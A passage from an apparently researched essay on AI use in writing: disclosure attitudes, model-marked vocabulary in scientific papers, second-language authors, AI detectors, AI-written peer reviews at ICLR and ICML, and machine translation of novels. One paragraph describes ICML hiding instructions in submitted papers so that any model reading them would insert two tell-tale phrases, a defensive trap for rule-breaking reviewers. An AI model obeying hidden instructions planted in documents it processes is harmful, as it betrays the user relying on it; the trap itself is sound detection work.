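- *Intentionality*: whether the writer had a clear plan and steered the model towards it.
- *Directness*: how much of the model's text went into the final version with few changes.

Writers' odds of thinking disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower than readers'. If 80% of readers thought disclosure necessary in some situation, their odds would be 4 to 1. The writers' odds would be about 0.8 to 1, so about 45% of them would think it necessary.

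That figure exaggerates the general gap. The statistical model lets the gap between readers and writers depend on the four features, so 79.7% applies only when all four are low. Its coefficients imply that the writers' odds were about 52% lower on average across the situations, so if 80% of readers said yes, about 66% of writers would. When the writer had steered the model towards a clear plan and the other features were low, the gap almost disappeared:

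$$e^{-1.593} \approx 0.20 \qquad\text{but}\qquad e^{-1.593+1.547} \approx 0.96$$

These are the writers' odds as a fraction of the readers' odds, first without a clear plan and then with one. The gap was therefore largest when the writer had let the model take the lead. Readers most wanted to know about those cases, but writers felt much less need to tell them. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the difference came from the role, not from the kind of person who writes. A site that leaves disclosure to its authors will probably miss some of the cases readers care about most, as the EA Forum seems to have done.

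The results fit LessWrong's agreement with Nanda fairly well. Readers saw less need for disclosure when the writer had a clear plan, as someone who dictates a whole draft usually does. Both readers and writers saw more need for it when the model's wording went straight into the text. The site draws a similar line between light and heavy editing.

Neither the purpose of the text nor the effort behind it made a clear difference to whether participants wanted to be told about AI use. The study's hypothetical situations didn't include a forum, and regular LessWrong readers may be more demanding than the average participant. But if they feel the same way, the effort required by the 2025 rule, a minute for every 50 words, has little to do with whether they want to be told.

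## Scientific papers and peer reviews: help for second-language authors, and its costs

A scientific paper is testimony too. Most leading journals publish in English, but many authors think about their research in another language. If a model only corrects or translates their draft, they save time and readers still get the authors' own findings. However, readers used to learn something about a paper from how well its authors wrote it, and a model's help makes that harder. Peer reviews, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication, are a harder case because the journal mainly wants the reviewer's judgement.

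### How many papers show signs of a model

Language models overuse certain words, so when many researchers use a model, those words become more common across the literature, even if nobody can be sure about any single paper. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues used this in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) to estimate how many abstracts had been written or edited with a model, much as others estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. They projected word frequencies in biomedical abstracts from 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024, then compared the projection with the actual frequencies. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Covid had also changed researchers' vocabulary, but mostly by adding words for new subjects, such as "remdesivir", whereas nearly all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic.

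At that point, the researchers could say only that a model had processed at least 10% of abstracts. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) has since refined the method and applied it to about 1.2 million full papers.

The word "these" shows how it works. In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. So of every 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained the word anyway, and the 17 extra ones came from the other 67:

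$$\frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33}=\frac{0.17}{0.67}\approx 0.25$$

If models had added "these" to every abstract they edited, they would have edited about a quarter of the abstracts. Models don't add the word every time, so 25% is a minimum. To get closer to the true figure, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a set of such markers, because few texts edited by a model will lack all of them.

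By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model in December 2025. The share of full papers was 19% for all of 2023 and 52% for all of 2024. The estimate assumes that without models, vocabulary would have continued its trend from 2018 to 2022. Some people may have picked up these words from reading AI text, which would make the estimate too high, while others now avoid them on purpose. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of researchers said they used a model for help with writing, so the estimate is at least plausible.

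The 89% includes any paper with traces of a model, whether the author had one paragraph corrected or the whole paper drafted. Emi (2025), writing for the detector company Pangram, reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 9% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, consisted mostly of AI text. The fields and methods differ, but the two results together suggest that partial use is much more common than having a model write the paper.

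Model use also varies within a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that, in random 255-word passages from December 2025, a model had worked on 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections. Authors use the Discussion to interpret their results and say how confident they are, so a model that changes "may" to "does" can do more damage there than in the Methods.

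The estimates for 2025 differ widely between countries, with 28% in the UK and 85% in South Korea. The estimate was 37% for mainly English-speaking countries together and 72% for the rest of the world. These figures may overstate the gap, because native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the words that models overuse, as Kobak and colleagues point out. But people who write in a second language also have more reason to want help.

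### What it costs to write science in English

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Among researchers who had published only one paper in English, those from countries with moderate English proficiency, such as Spain, took about 51% longer to write a paper than native speakers did. Those from countries with low proficiency, such as Japan, took about 30% longer. Researchers further into their careers did not show this gap.

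Journals had rejected a paper because of its English for 38% of the first group and 36% of the second, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 43% of non-native speakers said journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3% of native speakers.

These are the researchers' own accounts, and some may have blamed their English for a rejection that had other causes. But the survey included only people who had published at least one English-language paper as first author, so it missed anyone who gave up before that. *Science over language*, which urges journals to take language bias seriously, cites evidence that reviewers and editors often consider a study scientifically weaker when its English is less fluent than a native speaker's.

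Many researchers had help with their English before language models. In Amano and colleagues' survey, those from Spain and similar countries tended to ask someone to check it as a favour, while Japanese researchers tended to pay an editing service. Researchers from poorer countries with low English proficiency, such as Nepal and Bangladesh, had neither kind of help for most of their papers, so a cheap model is probably most useful to them.

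Hernandez (2026), in *80% AI Generated*, makes a similar argument about inequality within universities. He is an academic who writes in English and Spanish, and he recalls that producing the orderly text his profession demanded felt like "translation under duress". He had to translate from concepts and mental images as well as from another language. His doctoral adviser, Elizabeth Bates, once wrote 25 pages in an hour and a quarter, but even she had an assistant, Meiti Opie, who corrected her grammar and references and cleaned up her prose. Opie also helped the students with their papers. Hernandez thinks that the people most comfortable calling AI help illegitimate have usually had human help like this, which nobody scans for.

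The comparison is fair when the model does what Opie did. But Hernandez, describing his own habits in *Writing Fast and Slow*, says the model turns his "associative, web-like thinking" into a sequential argument, which is more than translating. He noticed that it also added formulaic contrasts and other tics to his English. When he dictated stories in Spanish and had the model tidy the grammar and transitions, his voice mostly survived. One reader pointed out that he had changed both the language and the kind of writing, so he can't tell which made the difference.

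### More papers, and prose that misleads reviewers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists who started using a model published more, and that second-language authors gained most. Both patterns would be expected if writing in English holds scientists back. The study covered 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024.

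They identified model use by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, comparing word frequencies in the two versions, and looking for later abstracts that resembled the rewritten ones. They counted an author as an adopter from their first such abstract onwards. Adopters then posted more papers than similar researchers who hadn't adopted a model: 36% more on arXiv, which covers fields such as physics and computer science, 53% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

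Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, 43% on arXiv and about 89% on each of the other two sites. Researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries had increases ranging from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if a model helps with English.

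Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the models caused the whole increase. Someone who posts ten papers in a year has more chances to produce an abstract that looks AI-written than someone who posts one, so the date of "adoption" may tend to fall in a productive period that would have happened anyway. More papers also don't necessarily mean more science, since an author can divide the same results among several papers.

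They also tested whether complex prose went with quality. They measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and the number of syllables in its words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of a model, but with a lower chance among papers that had them. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, which included the rejected papers.

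This resembles what happened to cover letters, where employers could no longer learn much from tailoring once a model could do it. But if complex prose had merely become uninformative, it would have no link with quality. Kusumegi and colleagues think complex AI-written language often disguises weak science. Another possibility is that the most complex AI-assisted prose comes from authors who accepted the model's wording with little editing and took as little care over their research. The study can't separate these explanations.

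Either way, a reviewer who still takes sophisticated prose as a good sign will often be wrong. This partly helps second-language authors, because reviewers have less reason to hold plain or awkward English against them. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may start relying on an author's reputation and institution instead. That would undo some of the benefit of the models for researchers outside the well-known universities.

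The public may also find papers harder to read. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21 million abstracts and found that in 2024 the vocabulary became more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The change was greater among authors in countries where English isn't the main language. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may let more people write science while making it less accessible to outsiders.

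Researchers can also use the time they save to add more to each paper. *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (Gureckis, 2026) describes human research that a model has polished beyond what used to be normal. Authors once had to decide whether an extra table or analysis was worth the effort. Now a model can produce one in seconds, but reviewers still have to read it.

They also have more papers to read. Journal editors in applied linguistics and writing studies said that submissions had doubled or even tripled in a year, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026).

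### Do detectors still accuse second-language writers?

The best-known argument against editors using AI detectors to screen submissions comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

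The likely reason is that people with a small vocabulary write more predictably, which many of these tools treated as a sign of AI writing. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 12%. Using AI could therefore make a writer less likely to be accused of using it.

Later tests suggest that the problem depends heavily on the tool. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, found that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below the company's recommended minimum of 300 words.

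Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available AI-text detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing service where one of the researchers works. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a model like ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags every manuscript is useless for any author, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show whether detectors wrongly flag second-language authors more often. It does show that second-language authors should worry about which detector an editor uses.

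Corrections by a human editor also changed the results. A detector called MAGE flagged 16.7% of these older manuscripts before editing and 7.6% after, while another, Fast-DetectGPT, went from 25.2% to 31.6%. Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, the commercial tools that an editor or teacher is more likely to have.

The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to the best current detectors. Emi puts Pangram's false-positive rate at one in 100,000 for scientific papers on arXiv, though this is again a company's own figure and he doesn't break it down by first language.

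Second-language authors also risk having an editor wrongly infer that their ideas aren't their own when a detector correctly identifies a model's wording. GPTZero classed Hernandez's recent essays as 70% AI, 10% mixed and 20% human. He then rewrote one in his own voice without changing its ideas, accepted only grammar corrections from Claude, and got a score of 100% human. He concludes that the detector responds to cosmetic features and doesn't measure the thinking. He is right, but the first result wasn't necessarily an error, since he had used a model to write those essays. That result doesn't show that the ideas weren't his.

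### The reviews at ICLR 2026

In late 2025, authors who had submitted papers to ICLR began to suspect that models had written some of their reviews. One said that a reviewer had asked 40 AI-generated questions. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a bounty for an analysis, which Pangram carried out. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports totals of 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. Pangram classed 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some sign of AI in more than half.

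Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers, using about 9,000 papers that each had one review Pangram classed as wholly human and one it classed as wholly AI. They write in the abstract that the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in their results differ by only 0.3 (4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones).

They also had GPT-4o list the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers were 32% more likely than the AI reviews to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise its clarity, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. These are relative differences. Humans praised clarity in 17% of their reviews, so the AI reviews did so in roughly 12% or 13%.

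Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. He argues that if reviewers had used a model only to rephrase their opinions, the scores would have been the same, so they must have had the model judge the paper too. But reviewers who used a model may differ from those who didn't. Someone in a hurry, or reviewing outside their field, might be more likely to use one and also more reluctant to give a low score. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers.

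Both analyses depend on Pangram, a company that sells AI detection and ends its post by urging conferences to adopt it. Mistakes on purely human text can't explain the 21%. When Pangram ran the same tool on ICLR reviews from 2022, the tool wrongly classed about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI and none as fully generated. Even if it wrongly classed one in 10,000 as fully generated, that would be only about eight of the 75,800 reviews.

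Reviews that a person wrote and a model polished are a bigger problem. In tests on about 50,000 reviews, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* found that detectors frequently classed such reviews as AI-written. Some of the 15,899, though nobody knows how many, may therefore come from reviewers who formed their own opinion, perhaps in Korean or Spanish, and had a model put it into good English.

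A model's review may also sometimes be better than a human's. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a language model judge gave reviews by two of three models much higher overall scores than human reviews. Humans consistently did better than all three models only on conciseness. This is weak evidence, because a model may favour text like its own. But human reviewers don't set a very high standard. In an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the organisers had planted in a paper, though GPT-4 could find some such flaws.

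### What happened when ICML set different rules

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at ICML 2026, another major machine learning conference. Their paper, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), also describes the earlier one. Submissions to ICML had risen from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661. The organisers set two rules for reviewers. One banned models altogether. The other let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

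Of the reviewers who would accept either rule, the researchers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores differed by 0.002 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviewers allowed to use a model wrote slightly longer reviews. Separately, the researchers randomly moved some papers from limited use to the ban, which made almost no difference to the acceptance rate (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% otherwise).

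This doesn't show that a review written by a model would give the same score as a human one, because many reviewers ignored the rules. Pangram classed 48% of a sample of reviews from the banned group as human-written, compared with 35% from the other group. The rules therefore changed the result for only about 13 reviews in every 100. If each of those had scored 0.3 points higher, as at ICLR, the average would have risen by about 0.04. The experiment couldn't have told that from zero, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.07. (The two conferences also use different scales, so this is only a rough comparison.)

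ICML also caught offenders without a detector, by hiding an instruction in each paper under the ban for any model reading it to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The method worked only if a reviewer gave the file to a model and left both phrases in the review, yet it flagged about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews. ICML punished 398 reviewers who had papers of their own at the conference, rejecting 497 submissions.

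In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use admitted at least one forbidden use. They often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. These figures are probably too low, because the survey excluded people caught by the trap and only about 7% of all reviewers took part. They are also well below what Pangram's results suggest, though it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from reviewers not reporting their use and how much from detector errors.

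### What authors and reviewers may do

Early in 2023, some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. Publishers soon banned this, as Kobak and colleagues report, and some also banned undisclosed use. The ban applies however much of the text the model wrote. Just as Opie improved Bates's prose without becoming an author, a model might write most of a paper without becoming one. An author has to answer for the paper, which may mean explaining a method to a critic, correcting an error or facing a fraud investigation. If a model could be listed as an author, the human authors could blame it for a false result, and no one could hold it responsible.

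According to Emi, ICLR lets authors use a model to help draft a paper and assist with the research, but they must disclose this and remain responsible for everything in the paper. Reviewers can use a model to help with spelling and grammar. Having a model write the whole review may break ICLR's code of ethics, because the reviewer would be presenting an opinion that isn't theirs as their own and might be sharing a confidential paper.

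Rules for reviewers differ widely. Kim and colleagues compared those in force in 2025 and 2026:

| Where | What a reviewer may use a model for |
|---|---|
| CVPR 2026, ICML 2025 | Nothing |
| CHI and other conferences of the ACM, a computing society | Grammar, spelling and clarity, without showing the model the paper |
| Nature | Language edits; the reviewer may share the paper, but not with "unsecured or public AI tools" |
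| NeurIPS 2025 | Language edits and understanding concepts |
| ACL Rolling Review | Language edits, background help and checking proofs |
| ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 | No use explicitly forbidden, but reviewers must disclose all of it, "whether cosmetic or not" |

Researchers put the limit on acceptable use in much the same place as the middle rows. Respondents to the ICML survey broadly supported using a model to polish a review, but were more cautious about using one to assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Among reviewers who had used a model, 74% used it to edit or polish their text and 67% to help them understand the paper. Authors were more divided, and for 29% of papers they insisted on reviewers who would use no model at all. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2025 Nature survey in which researchers often reported using a model to translate their draft papers, and often didn't disclose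 it.

A rule that lets reviewers use a language model to polish their reviews but not to judge the paper makes sense in principle, because it helps second-language reviewers express their own opinions in fluent English. But an editor who sees only the finished review can't reliably tell whether the model polished it or supplied the judgment. A complete ban is easier to check, though *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* warns that it would mostly catch careless reviewers and teach determined ones to hide their use better. It would also take language help away from people who use it honestly.

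A model can also comment on a review after the reviewer has written it. ICLR tried this in 2025 in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and that evaluators who didn't know which reviews had received feedback found the revised ones more informative. In later interviews and surveys, some of these reviewers still had concerns about fairness and accountability.

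## Translating books by machine: speed, access and the translator's choices

A Korean scientist who has a model translate a paper into English can usually read the result and spot any changed claims. Novelists often can't read the translations of their books, and their foreign readers can't read the originals, so the translator may be the only person who ever compares the two. A model can now translate a novel in an afternoon for about two dollars. In the best recent experiment, readers of English couldn't reliably tell a model's translation from a professional's, but they still tended to prefer the professional's. Many books, though, won't be translated at all unless a machine does it.

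### One sentence by Marzia Grillo

A sentence in a short story by the Italian writer Marzia Grillo mentions a poster on a wall beside a house. Julia Pelosi-Thorpe and Lourdes Contreras, who translated the story into English, discuss the sentence in Hopscotch Translation's *Hopscotch Summer 2023 Translators Forum* (2023). The table compares parts of their version with another defensible translation.

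| Grillo | Pelosi-Thorpe and Contreras | Another possible version |
|---|---|---|
| *E i padri, allora?* | What about fathers? | And what about the fathers, then? |
| *recitava un manifesto sul muro* | read a poster on the wall | asked a poster on the wall |
| *una casa in affitto* | a house that had been leased | a house to let |

*Allora* means "then" or "so". With "then", the question reads like a reply in the middle of an argument. Without it, the question is shorter and sounds more like a slogan. Contreras felt the English question already had the right tone, so they left the word out. The Italian article can mean either "fathers" in general or "the fathers", which could be particular men, so the translators also had to choose between those.

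The description of the house is harder to translate. *In affitto* can mean that the house is available to rent or that a tenant already rents it. Grillo adds that the price is still reasonable, which could refer to the rent being advertised or to the rent of someone who moved in before rents went up. Pelosi-Thorpe and Contreras chose the second meaning. A translator who wanted to keep both might try "a rental".

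In August 2023, Pelosi-Thorpe gave the sentence to ChatGPT and to DeepL, a translation program. Both kept "then". ChatGPT made the house "for rent" and DeepL made it "rented", and a reader of either translation wouldn't have known there was a choice. ChatGPT also wrote "It recited a manifesto on the wall", confusing the Italian word for "poster" with the English word it resembles. An editor would catch that mistake at once, and current models probably wouldn't make it. But "a house for rent" is good English, so an editor would have to check the Italian to see that the meaning was in doubt.

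A human translator in a hurry could miss the ambiguity too. The test was also a little unfair, because someone who has read the whole story may know whether anybody lives in the house, and a model given all of it could use the same clues.

### What publishers and platforms have done

In 2024, Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest publisher in the Netherlands, planned a trial using AI to help translate books into English. According to Publishers Weekly, the trial would include fewer than ten books, all commercial fiction whose English rights the company didn't expect to sell. The company asked the authors for permission and planned a single round of editing.

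On 15 December 2025, the French association of literary translators (ATLF, 2025) and a campaign group said that dozens of regular translators for the romance publisher Harlequin in France had received phone calls ending their work. They said an agency, Fluent Planet, would machine-translate the novels and hire freelancers for post-editing, which means correcting the machine's translation instead of translating from the original.

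HarperCollins France, which owns Harlequin in France, told Publishers Weekly (2026) that it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet and had not published any Harlequin series using machine translation alone. This is consistent with the translators' account, in which people would correct the output. Fluent Planet's description is harder to reconcile with that account, because Literary Hub quotes the agency as saying that professional literary translators carry out "systematic human translation", with software as a support. HarperCollins France said that sales were falling and that it wanted to keep publishing as many books as possible at prices such as €4.99. Publishers Weekly doesn't mention any plan by either publisher to tell readers about the AI.

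Amazon labels each book in its store that was translated by Kindle Translate, a service it launched in November 2025 for self-published authors. By June 2026 the service could translate between English and Spanish, German, French, Italian or Portuguese, according to Amazon (2025). Software checks each translation for accuracy and quality, and authors can then preview it or have it published automatically. The preview is a weak safeguard, because an author who needs a German translation usually can't judge one. Amazon says customers give these books more than four stars on average, but most of those customers can't compare the translation with the original either.

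In the preface to the Chinese edition of a book by the American science writer Neil Shubin, the translator says that two translators worked on it, "me and AI". The AI produced a rough first version, and the translator felt more like a reviser. The news outlet 紫牛新闻 described the case in *AI成了第一位译者？* (2026) ("Has AI become the first translator?").

In the fastest case, a 21-year-old literature student in China uploaded an unlicensed Chinese translation of Haruki Murakami's novel *The Tale of KAHO* four hours after it went on sale in Tokyo on 3 July 2026, according to Sixth Tone's *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* (2026). The official Chinese edition of Murakami's previous novel took 18 months. The student's program split the book into overlapping pieces, sent them to the Chinese model DeepSeek, kept a glossary of names and had the model review the result. This cost him 13 yuan, or $1.90. Nobody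 read the translation before he uploaded it. He then noticed that the heroine's nicknames were inconsistent and some phrases sounded mechanical, so he improved the program and ran it again. Many readers were delighted with the translation.

### Which version readers prefer

In a study published in 2022, before today's models existed, Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral compared three ways of translating a Kurt Vonnegut story into Catalan and Dutch: translation by professionals without a machine, machine translation corrected by professionals (post-editing), and raw machine translation. Reviewers scored the unaided translations highest for creativity, the post-edited ones second and the raw output last.

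Readers' responses were less consistent. In a follow-up with 223 people, published in 2024, Catalan readers found the unaided human translation more engaging and enjoyable than the other two. Dutch readers gave the post-edited version higher scores than the unaided one, and enjoyed the English original most. So readers don't always enjoy a more creative translation more.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of recent models. It compares published English translations with machine translations of the openings of 15 acclaimed novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Each opening is about 7,600 words long in English. For the machine versions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a style guide for each book, GPT-5.4 translated the opening in pieces, and the two models reviewed the results and sent weak passages back for revision.

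The researchers hired fifteen keen readers online. Each read both versions of two openings without knowing which was which. At least a day later, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words.

| What readers did | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose a version after reading both openings | Human in 19 of 30 comparisons |
| Chose a version of each short passage | Human in 522 of 772 comparisons |
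| Guessed which opening came from a machine | Right in 17 of 30 comparisons |

The first result could easily be chance, and the two readers of each book agreed on the better version for only six of the 15 books. The preference in the short passages, 68% to 32%, is statistically significant, but it varied widely by book. The share of passages in which readers preferred the machine ranged from 4% for one book to 88% for the novel *Hooked*.

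The machine's writing was less even. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of its passages, compared with 12% of passages by human translators. In the opening of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, the machine wrote that a man's "legs refuse obedience", while the published translation reads "your legs won't do what they're told to". Polish has a common expression in which tired legs refuse obedience, so the machine's version is probably more literal but sounds much stranger than the original.

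In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have liked a text more because they believed a person had translated it, or assumed that the better text must be human. The study can't separate these two explanations. Some readers relied on supposed signs of AI, such as long dashes, which didn't help them.

The readers never saw the originals, so they judged the English without being able to check its accuracy. They also read only openings, where a model has little plot to keep track of. On the other hand, newer models may already do better, and the study's human translators were probably better than average because the novels were acclaimed.

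Ferstler and colleagues also ran a small test of translation into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, with two books and five readers. The machine did much worse in these languages. Readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five correctly identified the machine. In Polish, it had replaced the ordinary word for an obituary with a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". Some of these readers were researchers or volunteers, and five people are too few to rank languages. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes well in English writes equally well in Polish. For readers of English, the gap between human and machine translation has narrowed a great deal but hasn't closed.

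### Why automatic scores favour the machine

Publishers who want to save money on translation may also want software to check it. Ferstler and colleagues tried three automatic measures on the same passages, and all three scored the machine's translations higher than the published translators'. One of them, which has a language model answer questions about a translation's quality, gave the machine 0.996 out of 1 and the published translators 0.920. The obvious weakness of that result is that the machine had revised its translations using a modified version of the same questions. The other two measures were not used in the revision.

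Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, offer a possible explanation. They compared human translations of 106 novels with versions by Google Translate and a small open model. To measure fluency, they trained a classifier to distinguish novels originally written in English from translated ones by grammar alone. It classified 28% of the human translators' paragraphs as more likely to be original English than translated, compared with 21% of Google's and 15% of the small model's. For faithfulness, they used one of the measures on which the machine had scored better in the other study.

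Translated paragraphs tended to score lower for faithfulness when their grammar was closer to that of novels written in English. The link was weak, especially in long paragraphs, and the English novels used for comparison all dated from before 1931. Still, it fits the idea that human translators sometimes depart from the wording of the source text to write better English, and that they score lower on automatic measures as a result.

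A reanalysis of Ferstler and colleagues' passages supports this conclusion. The Publisher's *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026) reports that Vitalii Vlasiuk, an engineer who co-founded the AI company Transept, found that AI systems kept 89% to 98% of the units of meaning, while the published translators reworked the text far more.

Some readers don't want a translator to rework the text. Two people who had been posting their own translation of *The Tale of KAHO* took it down because they thought the AI version was almost perfectly faithful. One of them argued in the AI version's favour, telling Sixth Tone that human translators can't be this faithful because they read the whole book first and fit every sentence to their interpretation of it. Some Chinese readers quoted by 紫牛新闻 also prefer AI because they think human translators impose their own tastes on a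 book. But when the original is ambiguous, as with Grillo's house, even a faithful translator has to interpret it.

### Why translators say post-editing constrains them

In post-editing, the machine does more than the dull part of the work, because its draft settles the order of each sentence, its tone and most of its ambiguities before the translator can apply any judgement. A post-editor looks for errors, and "a house for rent" doesn't look like one. Similarly, when people edited a model's draft of wedding vows, the result stayed closer to the model's style than to their own.

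In The Guardian's *Dutch publisher to use AI to translate ‘limited number of books’* (2024), Michele Hutchison, who won the International Booker prize for a translation from Dutch, says that post-edited text may be smooth on the surface but is "likely to be very bland". Lei Yun, a Chinese editor and translator, similarly says that the AI drafts translators now polish are fluent, logical and almost free of grammatical mistakes, but that nothing in them suggests anyone hesitated over a word. If publishers use the same model to translate many authors, those authors may also begin to sound alike.

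Guerberof-Arenas and Toral's creativity scores support this complaint, because professionals who started from machine output produced less creative translations than those who started from the original. But the machine in that experiment tended to translate literally. A better draft might constrain translators less, or it might be harder to depart from because less of it looks wrong. Nobody has repeated the three-way comparison with a model as good as those in Ferstler and colleagues' study.

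The European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) objects even to the term "post-editing", which in its view implies that the machine has already produced a literary translation and the person only tidies it up. It prefers terms such as "reworking".

Translators can also make the first set of choices themselves and then use the tools to edit. Contreras writes her own rough drafts, uses DeepL to help correct mistakes in them, and uses ChatGPT to check whether an English expression is idiomatic.

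### Less work and lower pay

CEATL surveyed 1,785 people in January 2026. Facchini (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, reports that nearly 30% had received fewer assignments because of AI, by their own account, while around half had seen no change in their workload. About a third had been offered post-editing work, and most of them had declined it. Nearly three-quarters of those who accepted said it paid less than ordinary translation, though this figure probably comes from fewer than 300 people. CEATL's president, Francesca Novajra, said that some post-editing jobs could take more effort than translating from scratch. Of all respondents, 37% had considered leaving the profession, most often because of AI.

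These translators weren't a random sample. CEATL's invitation asked recipients to pass the survey on to colleagues, and said the answers would help it defend translators' interests before European policymakers, so people whose work had suffered had more reason to reply. Still, about 70% had experimented with AI or used it in connection with their work, so most had some experience of the tool they were judging.

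Post-editing seems to have become much more common. In CEATL's October 2023 survey, only about 10% of respondents had ever been asked to do it (CEATL, 2024). The two surveys reached different people, but a rise from a tenth to a third is large. Translators can also report more accurately whether a publisher has offered them post-editing than why they have lost work.

Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in 2024. Of the translators who responded, 36% said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income, according to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*. WritersServices puts the total number of respondents at 787, but that includes writers and illustrators, so the percentages for translators are based on fewer people.

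There is little public information about rates for post-editing books. One French translator, Thomas Crespellière, described an offer of €0.03 to €0.04 a word, according to Slator's *The State of AI in Literary Translation*. That is €2,400 to €3,200 for an 80,000-word novel. A 2022 Authors Guild survey put the average rate for literary translation in the United States at 13 cents a word, as Publishers Weekly reports, or $10,400 for the same novel. The comparison is rough, because the countries differ and Crespellière's figure is a single offer, but at those rates post-editing would have to take about a quarter to a third as long as translating to pay as much per hour.

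The translators who lost their work at Harlequin had little protection. ATLF points out that the publisher didn't have to formally dismiss them or give notice, even after 20 years of regular work, because French law treats them as authors, not employees. They can't claim unemployment benefit either.

### Books that nobody would otherwise translate

The best argument for machine translation is that most books are never translated by a person. Amazon says that fewer than 5% of the titles on its American site have been available in more than one language. A self-published novelist is unlikely to have $10,400 to spend on a German translation without knowing whether it will sell. Independent and nonprofit presses publish 86% of translated books in the United States, according to a Publishers Weekly analysis, but they have the least money to pay translators.

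For these books, it makes little sense to compare a model with a prizewinning translator, because an uneven translation that a third of readers might even prefer is much better than nothing for someone who wants the story. Richard Sarnoff of KKR, the investment firm that owns Simon & Schuster, described the choice for authors as "do you want it out there, or not?" in a discussion of AI-narrated audiobooks.

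The argument applies well to the Dutch trial, since the publisher chose books whose English rights it didn't expect to sell. It applies much less well to Harlequin, which already had people translating its novels. Murakami's Chinese readers were almost certain to get a human translation eventually, so the student got the book to them sooner, at the expense of whoever holds the rights. A cheap edition might also make it harder to interest a publisher in a better one later, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

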